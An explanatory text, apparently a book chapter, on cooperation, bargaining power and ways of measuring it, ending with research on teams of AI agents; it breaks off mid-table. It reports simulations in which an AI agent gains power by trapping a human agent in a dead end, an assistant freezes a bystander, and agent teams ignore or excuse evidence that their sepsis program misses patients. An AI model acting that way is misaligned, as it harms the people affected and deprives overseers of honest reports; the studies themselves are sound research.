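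In larger coalitions, members can gain by leaving. Suppose a strong trader can make two deals per round, each worth 10 points, with any two of four weaker people. If all four unite and insist on five points per deal, they get 10 points between them, or 2.5 each. If one of them then leaves and offers to accept four, the strong trader will deal with the deserter every round and give the remaining coalition only one deal. The deserter gets four points and each loyal member gets about 1.7. If everyone reasons this way, no coalition will form.

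In practice, people desert less than this suggests. In 2001, Brent Simpson and Michael Macy gave participants the chance to free-ride on a coalition. Coalitions with more members than they needed were still surprisingly stable. In 2005, Simpson and Willer added penalties for free-riding. In negatively connected networks, the weaker people then earned much more, and the strong person got less than half of the points. Coalitions made no difference in positively connected networks, where people were not competing for a place.

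Trade unions are the obvious counterpart outside the laboratory. Domhoff cites a study of 18 Western democracies that found more equal incomes where unions were strong and social democratic parties were successful. This correlation cannot show that unions caused the equality, but it is what we would expect if workers who bargain together keep more of what they produce. In the laboratory, coalitions formed more readily in small networks than in large ones, which suggests that a workforce of thousands may find it harder to organize.

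New partners can also weaken a strong position. If a newcomer joins the row of three next to the person on the right, two deals can take place in each round, so the total rises from 10 points per round to 20. The person on the right also no longer needs the one in the middle. But if the newcomer can trade only with the middle person, three people compete for one deal and the middle person becomes even stronger. A newcomer therefore helps the weak only by giving them another possible partner. Willer and colleagues found that power differences generally decrease as a network gains more connections.

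Concern for fairness can also restrain powerful people. In 1983, Cook and colleagues restricted what participants knew because a wish for equal outcomes might otherwise have influenced the bargaining. This helped them isolate the effect of position, but the knowledge they withheld matters in ordinary life. Colleagues often know roughly what each other earns, and someone who takes nine tenths of every deal may soon get a bad reputation.

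The form of exchange also matters. The sociologist Linda Molm and colleagues compared negotiated deals with reciprocal exchange, in which people do each other favours without agreeing on terms or knowing whether they will get anything back. In their experiments, people in reciprocal exchange used their power less and trusted their partners more, and outcomes were more equal. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* reports that the results supported the underlying logic of the theory being tested but only some of its specific predictions.

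Partners who deal with each other repeatedly may become attached. In *Commitment in exchange relations*, Lawler and Yoon found in three experiments that committed partners gave each other small gifts and stayed together even when they had attractive alternatives. But commitment grew more easily between people with equal power, so it probably offers the least protection to weaker partners, who need it most. It can even hurt them, because someone who will never leave cannot get better terms by threatening to leave.

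Some models suggest that people in central positions may lose their advantage or never have one. Noah Friedkin's model predicts that a central person's initial advantage shrinks over repeated rounds, and data from earlier experiments agreed with this prediction. In another model, others may expect well-connected people to drive a hard bargain and so approach them less often. Well-connected people may then do better in each deal but make fewer deals.

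In a chapter that Buskens and colleagues summarise, Andreas Flache analysed groups that have a tightly connected core and a loosely connected edge and produce something that benefits everyone. He concluded that people at the edge may sometimes exploit those in the core. At a village festival, for example, the few people who know everybody might do most of the organising because they would be most embarrassed if it failed, while people who hardly know anyone turn up and enjoy it. The organisers would have more influence over the festival, but they may have less time for everything else they want to do.

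## Measuring how much power is created and how much is transferred

Cooperation can produce something new and change who has how much at the same time. To find out which effect is larger in a particular case, we need to separate them. Game theorists have a way to do this for two people who can count their gains in money.

### Splitting a game in two

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, call their method the cooperative-competitive value, or "coco value." It splits a game into a part where the players' interests coincide and a part where they are directly opposed. Every two-player game has exactly one such split (*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, 2011).

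In the following game, Rhea chooses a row and Colin chooses a column at the same time. Each cell gives Rhea's payoff in pounds, then Colin's.

| | Colin: left | Colin: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Rhea: top** | 6, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Rhea: bottom** | 4, −1 | 2, 0 |

Colin earns £1 more by choosing right, whichever row Rhea chooses. Rhea can see this, so she chooses bottom, and she gets £2 and he gets nothing. Top left would give them £8 in total, but without an agreement Colin would choose right if Rhea chose top, because he would get £3 instead of £2.

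The shared part of each outcome is the average of the two payoffs. The opposed part is how far each player's payoff is above or below that average.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Shared part, for each player | Rhea's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top left** | 6, 2 | 4 | +2 |
| **Top right** | 1, 3 | 2 | −1 |
| **Bottom left** | 4, −1 | 1.5 | +2.5 |
| **Bottom right** | 2, 0 | 1 | +1 |

In the shared part, both players want the highest number, which is 4. In the opposed part, Rhea wants her advantage as large as possible and Colin wants it as small as possible. She can guarantee an advantage of at least 1 by choosing bottom, and he can stop her getting more than 1 by choosing right. The opposed part is used only to measure how strong each player's position is, and nobody plays it.

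Coco value = highest shared part + the player's own advantage

Rhea's coco value is therefore 4 + 1 = 5, and Colin's is 4 − 1 = 3. To reach these amounts, they agree to play top left, and Rhea pays Colin £1 out of her £6.

The agreement raises the total from £2 to £8, and each player gains £3. If power is an amount, both have more of it. But Rhea is still £2 ahead, as she was before the agreement, so if power is an excess over others, as in Hobbes's early definition, neither player's power has changed. Her share of the total has fallen from 100% to 62.5%, so by that measure the result is more equal. All three descriptions are correct, and we cannot determine from the calculation which of them describes power.

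### Agreements that transfer

Both players receive the same shared part, so the gap between them after an agreement is always twice the stronger player's advantage. If the gap would have been different without the agreement, the agreement also transfers power between them.

In one of Kalai and Kalai's examples, only the first player has a choice. She can let both players have $2, or keep her $2 and leave the second player with nothing. The coco value gives her $3 and him $1, because she can take away his $2 without losing any money herself. If she would otherwise have let both have $2, the agreement creates nothing and moves $1 from him to her, much like the shopkeeper's payment to the gang. But if carrying out this threat would cost her more than him, it gains her nothing, and the coco value is $2 each.

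Another of their examples involves both creation and transfer. Two hot-dog sellers each choose between the airport, which has 40 customers a day, and the beach, which has 200 if it is sunny and none if it is cloudy. Sun and cloud are equally likely. The first seller makes $1 per hot dog and the second makes $2. The sellers' coco values depend on who knows the weather in advance.

| Who knows the weather | First seller | Second seller | Total |
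|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | $95 | $145 | $240 |
| **Only the first** | $115 | $145 | $260 |
| **Only the second** | $85 | $175 | $260 |
| **Both** | $100 | $160 | $260 |

A forecast adds $20 to the two sellers' total whichever of them gets it. If the first seller gets it, she gains $20 and the second loses nothing. If the second seller gets it, he gains the $20 it creates plus $10 transferred from the first seller, because the forecast also makes him a stronger competitor.

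When one party gains a better alternative, money can be transferred to it without any being created. In another example, a manufacturer makes an item for $40 and a distributor sells it for $100, so they split the $60 profit and get $30 each. If another buyer offers the manufacturer $60 for the item, the manufacturer could make $20 without the distributor. The manufacturer's coco value then rises to $40 and the distributor's falls to $20, but the total is still $60. Cook and Yamagishi's rule for exchange networks gives the same split, because each side gets $20 more than it would from its best alternative.

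Researchers have begun to make similar measurements of AI programs. *PieArena* (2026), a test of negotiating agents built on language models, scores the total value of a deal separately from each side's share. It measures both against what the parties would have had without a deal.

### What the coco value assumes

Kalai and Kalai assume that a pound is worth the same to both players and that they can pay each other. If the payoffs were points of satisfaction, somebody would have to decide how many of Rhea's points equal one of Colin's. Suppose each of his points is worth two of hers. Doubling his payoffs to reflect this gives a coco value of 6 for Rhea and 4 for Colin, or 2 in his original points. They would then play top left with no side payment. Changing only the exchange rate would therefore widen the gap between them from 2 to 4, measured in the original points.

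Side payments also need someone to enforce them. If Rhea can take her £6 and refuse to pay the £1, Colin has less reason to choose left. Kalai and Kalai often have an arbitrator in mind, but point out that it may be hard to find one who can make countries keep their promises.

They argue that the coco value is a fair and efficient recommendation, but they do not claim that people actually divide their gains this way. The value follows from six conditions. One is that losing an option should never help a player. Another is that a player who is ahead in every possible outcome should not end up behind.

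Even so, the coco value's recommendation can seem unfair. One player can water a lawn, which is worth 1 to her and 5 to her neighbour. She would water it anyway, but the coco value gives them 3 each, so the neighbour must pay her 2. This may be reasonable if they own the lawn together. If she owns it and he only enjoys looking at it, Kalai and Kalai accept that it may be unfair to charge him. The split between creation and transfer therefore depends on property rights that the payoffs do not show.

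The formula also works only for two players, because with three or more there is no agreed way to measure each player's competitive strength. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) proposes a more general value that equals the coco value for two players.

### POWER when the total can change

The coco value measures what players get, while POWER measures how well they could do across the goals they might have. Stavrianos's theorem covers games with a fixed total, but his definition also applies to games like Rhea and Colin's. Rhea and Colin each have only one goal, so there is no need to average over goals.

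If Rhea chooses bottom and Colin chooses right, neither can do better by changing only their own choice. Rhea's POWER is 2 and Colin's is 0. If they play top left instead, Rhea's POWER is 6 and Colin's is 3, since he could get 3 by switching to right. Both have more POWER than before, so POWER is not scarce here.

The new total is 9, though, and the two can never earn more than 8 together. The extra 1 is what Colin would gain by breaking the agreement. POWER therefore counts his opportunity to cheat among the benefits of cooperating, even though Rhea would lose £5 if he cheated.

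Even when agents have identical rewards, their total POWER can be low. For example, two friends might each get 2 from meeting at a café, 1 from meeting at the station, and 0 from missing each other. If both habitually go to the station, each has a POWER of only 1, because going to the café alone would achieve nothing. They could double their POWER by agreeing to go to the café instead.

Stavrianos suggested studying games in which the players' rewards are neither identical nor fully opposed, with some measure of how far they agree. One candidate measures conflict by adding up each player's best possible payoff and subtracting the highest total they can reach together. The friends' conflict is 4 − 4 = 0, because both can have their favourite outcome at once. Rhea and Colin's conflict is 9 − 8 = 1.

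Matching pennies also has a conflict score of 1, although its players are complete opponents, so the score means little unless we adjust it for the size of the stakes. The score doesn't determine total POWER either. Rhea and Colin's conflict score is 1 however they play, but their POWER totals 2 in one outcome and 9 in another.

### Two agents in a maze

Experiments can show whether agents compete for POWER when their goals are neither identical nor opposed. In *Instrumental convergence* (2022), Edouard Harris and simonsdsuo put two simulated agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, in a maze of 31 cells. The agents' goals were random and independent of each other.

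The human agent first learned how best to pursue each of many possible goals in a fixed environment. The experimenters then held its behavior constant while the AI agent learned the best response to it for many goals of its own. This order reflects the assumption that a powerful AI would learn much faster than a person. Finally, the experimenters calculated both agents' POWER for all 961 combinations of positions.

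A correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, summarises the results. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. If the agents always had identical goals, the correlation would be 1, because they would receive the same rewards. With independent goals, it was negative in all four versions of the experiment.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
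|---|---|---|
| **Short-sighted agents** | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| **Far-sighted agents** | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The short-sighted agents valued a reward that came one step later at 10% of its immediate value, while the far-sighted agents valued it at 99%.

When the agents could not share a cell, they could get in each other's way. For short-sighted agents, this made the correlation less negative, because both had more POWER when they were apart. In one position, when the agents could share a cell, the human agent's POWER was 0.680 with the AI agent beside it in a corridor and 0.653 with the AI agent at a junction further away. When they could not share a cell, the figures were 0.640 and 0.651, so the human agent had more POWER with the AI agent at the junction.

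For far-sighted agents, the same rule made the correlation more negative. The AI agent had the most POWER where it could trap the human agent in a dead end, and the human agent had much less POWER there. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that signs of this trapping appeared quite suddenly as they made the agents more far-sighted.

The agents competed even when they could walk through each other, probably because each agent's rewards depended on where both of them were. An AI agent that moved freely could therefore disrupt a combination of positions that the human agent wanted. Two people who care only about their own position would have much less reason to compete.

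An earlier experiment on a three-by-three grid varied how often two agents had the same goal, with their goals independent the rest of the time. When their goals were always independent, the correlation between their POWER was about −0.5. It stopped being negative once the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2. So on that grid, with a modest overlap in goals, positions that gave one agent more POWER no longer tended to give the other less.

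These correlations do not show that total POWER is fixed. For example, if the human and AI agents have POWER of 0.6 and 0.7 in one position, and 0.5 and 0.9 in another, the human agent loses when the AI agent gains, but the total rises from 1.3 to 1.4. The human agent also never adapts to the AI agent, so its POWER in these experiments reflects how well its old habits work, and it might achieve more by learning new ones.

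### The range of outcomes within reach

POWER depends on which goals we think an agent might have. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, instead defines power by the outcomes an agent can bring about and how likely it can make each one. In the simplest of his four definitions, one situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers everything the other does and more. A stricter definition requires the agent's range of options to expand in every direction, as it might if the agent had more money to spend on any goal. The other two work the same way but ignore which particular outcomes are available, so a choice between tea and coffee gives as much power as a choice between juice and water.

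Many situations cannot be ranked in any of these ways. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and must choose between two kinds of influence. It can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or it can raise the chance of one outcome to a half and leave the other three at one sixth each.

| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent that wants to avoid one outcome** | Succeeds for certain | Succeeds 5 times in 6 |
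| **Agent that wants only one outcome** | Succeeds 1 time in 3 | Succeeds 1 time in 2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first kind of influence, and one that is hard to please prefers the second. Tarsney uses this example to prove that no complete ranking of power can always predict which situation an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. POWER gives each situation a number, but which situation ranks higher depends on how many agents of each type we average over.

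By Tarsney's definitions, several agents can each have complete power over the same thing. He imagines a group of shy friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested something else, the others would go along, so each could get any pizza they wanted. But if two of them asked for different pizzas, at least one would be disappointed. We therefore cannot add up their powers, just as we could not for the ten people who wanted translations from Ben.

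Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, but he leaves open exactly when gaining power means taking it from someone else.

### Power over others

None of these measures directly shows how much one agent can do to another. De Luca (2025), in *Mapping Power Relations*, measures this by asking what would happen if one player tried only to help or only to harm the other. In a simplified form, A's power over B is:

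(B's payoff if A tries to help − B's payoff if A tries to harm) ÷ (B's best possible payoff − B's worst possible payoff)

In the version used here, B keeps pursuing B's own interests. If Colin tries to help Rhea, she gets 6, and if he tries to harm her, she can still get 2. Her payoffs range from 1 to 6, so his power over her is (6 − 2)/(6 − 1), or 0.8. If Rhea tries to help Colin, he gets 3, and if she tries to harm him, he gets 0. His payoffs range from −1 to 3, so her power over him is (3 − 0)/(3 − (−1)), or 0.75. Although Rhea ends up with more money, Colin has slightly more power over her than she has over him.

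The table shows four measures for their game, with Rhea's figure first in each pair. The coco row includes the £1 side payment. The third row counts the outcomes each player can choose between if the other's choice stays the same.

| Measure | Without agreement | With agreement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coco value** | 2, 0 | 5, 3 | Goals the players might have had instead |
| **POWER** | 2, 0 | 6, 3 | Whether both can use their POWER at once |
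| **Outcomes within reach** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | How much each player wants those outcomes |
| **Power over the other** | 0.75, 0.8 | 0.75, 0.8 | Whether anyone uses it |

*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) takes a related approach to rules for sharing things out. It counts the different results a person can bring about for themselves (power-to) separately from those they can bring about for others (power-over). For example, Tom and Una are choosing from three bedrooms, and Tom chooses first. Una likes the attic best and the garden room second. Tom can have any of the three rooms, and his choice determines whether Una gets the attic or the garden room. Adding a fourth room that Una liked less than those two would increase power-to, because both would have one more room to choose from, but Tom's power over Una would stay the same.

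Joint power is harder to measure. *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT* measures how far each player's action shifts the expected result, and proves that these individual effects cannot add up to more than the total variation in the result. But they can add up to much less. In one example, everyone flips a coin and the group wins if the number of heads is odd. No single player can improve the odds while the others flip at random, so each has an impact of zero. Yet if they could all choose which side to show, they could win every time.

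### Losses to bystanders

An agreement can also affect people who had no part in it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* using empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. If someone has four equally likely moves that lead to four different places, their empowerment is 2 bits, and if all four lead to the same place, it is zero.

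The researchers generated 400 small grids, each with a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that learned to help only the user. Depending on the version of the experiment, the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in between 27% and 96% of the grids. Both extremes came from an assistant that could move any obstacle and freeze the bystander for three turns. It harmed the bystander in 96% of grids when it tried to work out the user's goal and help achieve it, but in only 27% when it tried to increase the user's empowerment. The researchers suspect that the first assistant treated the bystander as a nuisance to be stopped, while the second already accounted for the bystander's movements.

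These percentages also depend on the baseline, which was an assistant that acted at random. In one grid, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant didn't move the box because doing so would not help the user. Yang and colleagues count this as a loss of empowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box and let the bystander out, although the bystander lost nothing compared with having no assistant.

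## Whether teams of AI agents achieve more than single agents

Researchers can test whether cooperation adds ability more easily with AI agents than with people, because they can run the same program alone or in a team as often as they like. Most of these agents run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, and can also search the web, write code or use other tools. In a team, several agents work on one task and usually exchange messages.

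In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic described an early success in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent planned the research and had several subagents search at the same time. On an internal test, this team outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. One task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The team found the answers by dividing the job among its subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

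Six months later, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found much more mixed results in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from three companies and six sets of tasks. Across 260 combinations of model, task and design, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but the results varied greatly between tasks.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Change with a team, from worst to best design |
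|---|---|---|
| **Financial analysis** | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| **Web browsing** | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| **Office tasks** | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| **Command-line tasks** | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| **Fixing software** | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| **Planning in the game Minecraft** | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative, so the best financial team's rise from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as a gain of 81%.

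A team can beat a single agent for at least four reasons. It may use more computing, or its members may work in parallel, bring different skills or information, or catch each other's mistakes. More computing is not a benefit of cooperation as such. Somebody who runs a program ten times and keeps the best result uses ten times as much computing, but none of the runs uses another's results.

### More computing

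Researchers often measure a language model's work in tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many as a chat, or almost four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens".

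Being able to use more computation is still useful. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, but a team can split a long search among several agents. To find out whether cooperation itself helps, though, we need to compare a team with a single agent given the same amount of computation.

Kim and colleagues say they gave teams and single agents equal reasoning budgets, but their figures make this doubtful. Teams with a lead agent succeeded about as often overall as single agents (46.3% versus 46.6%), yet had only about a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which would be impossible if both had used the same number of tokens. The teams' gain in financial analysis may therefore come partly from extra computing. Their losses in Minecraft are harder to explain this way, since extra computing should have helped them.

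*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) controlled the budget more tightly, giving a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on the tokens they could use for thinking. The questions required several linked facts, such as a film's director and then that person's birthplace. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across four models and two sets of questions.

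| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single agent** | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| **Agents that debate** | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| **Agents with different roles** | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| **Agents that work in sequence** | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |

With only 100 tokens, no design could do much useful reasoning. The single agent was ahead at 1,000 tokens, and two of the team designs had almost caught up at 10,000. The single agent also used far fewer of the tokens it was allowed.

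Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory. Suppose C is everything a single agent can see, and M is a message that one team member writes from C for another:

information about the answer in M ≤ information about the answer in C

A detective's summary of a case file contains no more information about the culprit than the file itself, so an ideal reader with the whole file will do at least as well as an ideal reader with the summary.

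Unlike an ideal reader, a real language model can miss facts in a long or confusing text. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the tokens in the text with random ones, the single agent still did better than the agents working in sequence, but at 70% the team did clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead but did not reverse it.

The theorem also assumes that the single agent has all the information the team has. This is reasonable when the agents all start from the same question and can't look anything up, but less so when they run their own experiments, because each may discover something the others haven't.

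### A gain from sharing at equal cost

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work of this kind. Their 12 tasks included speeding up code for graphics chips, writing formal mathematical proofs and exploiting a flaw in a web browser. An automatic scorer could check every attempt, and each agent had 12 hours to improve its score.

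The researchers compared ten agents working separately with teams of ten that could post and read notes on a shared forum. The teams had no manager or assigned roles. All the agents ran on the same model for the same amount of time, and only the best result from each group counted. On average, a team scored higher than the best of ten separate agents on eight of the twelve tasks.

On one task, sorting the nodes of a network into categories, a single agent scored 52.1 on average. The best of ten agents working separately scored 69.1, so making more attempts added 17 points. A team of ten scored 79.0, so sharing added about ten more.

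This gain is a little surprising under dependence theory. Ana and Ben gained from swapping work because one could program and the other could translate, but these agents were copies of one model, with the same abilities. They could still help each other because they tried different things and learned from them. Within the first hour they were tagging their posts with labels such as WIN and FAIL, which saved teammates from repeating failed experiments. In one team, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes.

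Adding a second agent also helped more than giving one agent more time. On the network task, giving one agent 12 hours instead of six raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for six hours, the same number of agent-hours, raised the average by 5.4 points.

But ten separate teams of ten agents outperformed a single team of 100 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues compared them, by between 8% and 30%. On two of these tasks, the team of 100 also did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone. The researchers suggest that agents in a large team copy each other until they settle on one solution and stop exploring others.

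They explain the advantage of several small teams with a simple formula:

expected best score = average score + spread of scores × a number that grows slowly with the number of attempts

Spread here means the standard deviation, which measures how much scores typically differ from the average. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten attempts is about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 100 is about 2.5. On the network task, the standard deviation was 11.8 for single agents and 8.5 for teams of ten.

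| How 100 agents work | Average score | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| **100 separate agents** | 52.1 | 52.1 + 2.5 × 11.8 ≈ 82 |
| **Ten teams of ten** | 79.0 | 79.0 + 1.5 × 8.5 ≈ 92 |

A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it gets no benefit from luck. The ten small teams' actual advantage on this task was somewhat larger than the formula predicts. The formula correctly predicted the winner on nine of the 12 tasks.

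The largest gain was on a formal mathematics task that single agents rarely did well. The best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100, and the best of ten teams scored 54.8. Averaged over all 12 tasks, the ten teams scored 27% higher than 100 separate agents. GPT-5.6-sol is a stronger and more expensive model, but on four of eight tasks, teams running on the smaller model beat five GPT-5.6-sol agents for the same money.

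These are good reasons to think that sharing can make a team more capable at equal cost. But the researchers ran only one to five of the larger teams at each size, so the results for a team of 100 are less certain. The method also needs an automatic scorer. Someone choosing among ten business plans doesn't have one, and picking the best plan could be as hard as writing it.

### Work that can and cannot be divided

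Financial analysis divides naturally into separate tasks. Kim and colleagues describe a team in which one agent looked into news and regulation, another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A lead agent then combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and explored each part less thoroughly.

In the Minecraft tasks, by contrast, each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which takes one quick search, and another to check the supplies, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, while the others used up part of the budget on messages.

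Teams were also less likely to help when a single agent was already good at the task. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stopped helping once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time. This was their most robust result, although financial analysis and Minecraft planning differ in many ways besides difficulty.

Software falls in between, since programmers can write different parts of a program at once but the parts have to fit together. *CooperBench* (2026) gave two agents separate features to add to the same program, where their changes might conflict. Pairs using 2025 models succeeded only 25% of the time, a rate around 50% lower than when one agent wrote both features. In the few runs that went well, agents often divided up roles and resources or negotiated with each other.

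Teams running on newer models have done better. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, asked agents to rebuild 200 programs that they could run but whose code they could not see. A lead agent with four or five workers outperformed a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. The budgets were so different that we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from cooperation.

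A team whose workers only explored the program and helped to plan, while the lead wrote and tested the code alone, did as well as one that shared every stage, at half the cost. Extra planners kept discovering new things about the hidden program. Having more than four programmers or testers brought little further gain, because the lead then had more pieces of code to fit together or more reports that repeated each other. On a smaller set of tasks where the agents received an outline of the program, planning mattered less and sharing the programming helped most.

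Working in parallel does not always save time. In Anthropic's system, it cut the time for complex research by up to 90%. But in the coding experiments, teams whose lead waited for its workers took more than three times as long as a single agent. When the lead could keep working in the meantime, it sometimes finished the task before the workers reported back.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares the problems of AI teams to those of computer networks, where machines may hold conflicting versions of the same data or have to wait for the slowest one. These problems tend to get worse as the number of agents grows. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight members, but total token use kept rising as more joined. Using fewer tokens per agent is a sign of efficiency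 only if the applications are equally good, which these figures do not measure.

### Different skills, and strong members held back

Teams should gain the most when their members know different things, as Ana and Ben did. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* with teams of four agents that discussed for four rounds and then voted.

In one exercise, the agents imagined that they had crash-landed on the Moon and ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for survival. One agent received the reasoning of NASA's experts. Even when the others knew which agent had it, the team's ranking had 82% more error than the informed agent's own. In one discussion, the informed agent explained that a portable heater was not very useful because spacesuits control their own temperature. Another agent acknowledged the argument but proposed ranking the heater eighth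 as a compromise.

Teams that compromised more tended to do worse, and so did larger teams. Groups of people usually match their best member in this kind of exercise if they know who that is. But these agents used small, older models, and stronger models may be better at recognising a good argument.

The researchers also built teams from more capable models with different strengths and gave them five standard tests. They report that the teams' percentages of correct answers fell short by between 6.3% and 41.1% of what somebody would score by always knowing which member to trust on each question. The teams compare much more favorably with the best single model.

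| Test | Best single model | Team | Team told whom to trust | Always trusting the right member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General knowledge** (MMLU Pro) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| **Advanced science** (GPQA Diamond) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| **Short factual questions** (SimpleQA) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| **Very hard questions** (Humanity's Last Exam) | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| **Mathematics** (MATH-500) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79.0 |

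Without help, the teams came close to the best single model on every test except mathematics. When they knew which member was strongest on each question, they beat that model on four of the five tests. The researchers identified the strongest member by checking the answers, which a real user could rarely do. Still, the last column shows that the members together had knowledge that no single member had, and that the teams used only part of it.

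The teams pooled scattered facts better when they knew who had them. In an exercise about choosing a student president, each agent had private information about one candidate, and the team could identify the best choice only by combining all of it. The teams' error was 66% above the expert standard when nobody knew who had which information, and about 17% above it when everyone did, though with a wide margin of uncertainty.

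Studies also differ on where in a team a strong agent is most useful. On web browsing, Kim and colleagues found that strong subagents under a weak lead did better than weak subagents under a strong lead. On coding, Samway and colleagues found that the lead mattered most, though a mid-range lead with cheap workers still did 10.3% worse than a strong agent working alone. A strong agent may be most useful wherever the work is hardest, which would explain both results. In web browsing the subagents had to find the information, while in coding the lead had to turn the workers' reports into a working program.

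This would also explain why cheap workers were good value only for some jobs. A strong lead with cheap planners got almost half the improvement of an all-strong team for about 14% of the extra cost. When cheap workers wrote the code instead, the team did worse than the strong agent alone and cost more.

### Catching mistakes and spreading them

If one agent gets a figure wrong and another builds on it, a small mistake can ruin the whole result. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams that checked each other's work, either through a lead agent or in debate, made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents. Teams whose members worked separately and had their answers joined at the end made 4.6% more errors than single agents.

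The same study reports that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a lead agent. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, derived from records of the agents' activity. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents, not 17 times.

A lead agent can also make a team perform worse. Wang and colleagues replaced the forum in some of their teams with a manager that assigned the work and collected the reports. On three tasks, these teams did worse than both the forum teams and the separate agents. On one of them, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while an average forum team scored 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn from each other only through it. An automatic scorer was already checking every attempt, so the manager probably had fewer mistakes to catch than a manager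 in a financial team would.

More communication does not necessarily help. When Samway and colleagues let all the agents in a coding team message each other, teams with the two stronger models did no better, and teams with the weakest model scored 4.4 to 7.1 points lower. Most messages were progress reports to a lead agent that would receive the workers' results anyway.

The habit of compromising may also protect teams from sabotage. In the survival exercises, Pappu and colleagues told one agent to argue for the worst possible ranking, and this did little harm. The team may have given little weight to the saboteur's arguments for the same reason it gave too little to its expert's.

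### Diffusion of responsibility

A team can also fail to use an ability it has. Shen, Zhu and colleagues, in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, warned that agents may behave badly as a group even if their developers trained each one to behave well. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why.

In one experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, but discharging a patient with sepsis is fatal. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. The cheapest way to meet the safety goal was to treat 27 of them and discharge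 everyone else, which costs 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore could not meet both goals and had to decide which mattered more.

Either a single agent did the whole job, or a project manager divided it among eight coders, who could not talk to each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and no more than about five with the remaining two. A small gap on one task was a poor guide to the gap on another. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

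The two goals conflict, so a program that misses more patients usually also saves more money. These gaps therefore do not show that the teams were worse programmers, since they could have built a more cautious program but ended up with a cheaper one.

The researchers' main explanation is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when others could deal with it. People similarly pull less hard on a rope when they think they have help. Agents in the sepsis teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, and less often noticed that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they were more likely to ignore the problem, excuse it or leave it to somebody else. When the researchers accounted for whether anybody had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, 84% of the gap between teams and single agents disappeared.

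This is strong but not conclusive evidence for the sepsis task. Another Claude model read the records and judged how the agents had behaved. It already had the number of patients each program had missed, which may have influenced its judgements even though it had to quote evidence for each one. On the news task, the same behaviour consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

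The researchers also tried many ways of making the sepsis teams behave more like single agents.

| Change to the team | Result |
|---|---|
| **Agents review each other's work** | No reliable improvement, even when the reviews focused on safety |
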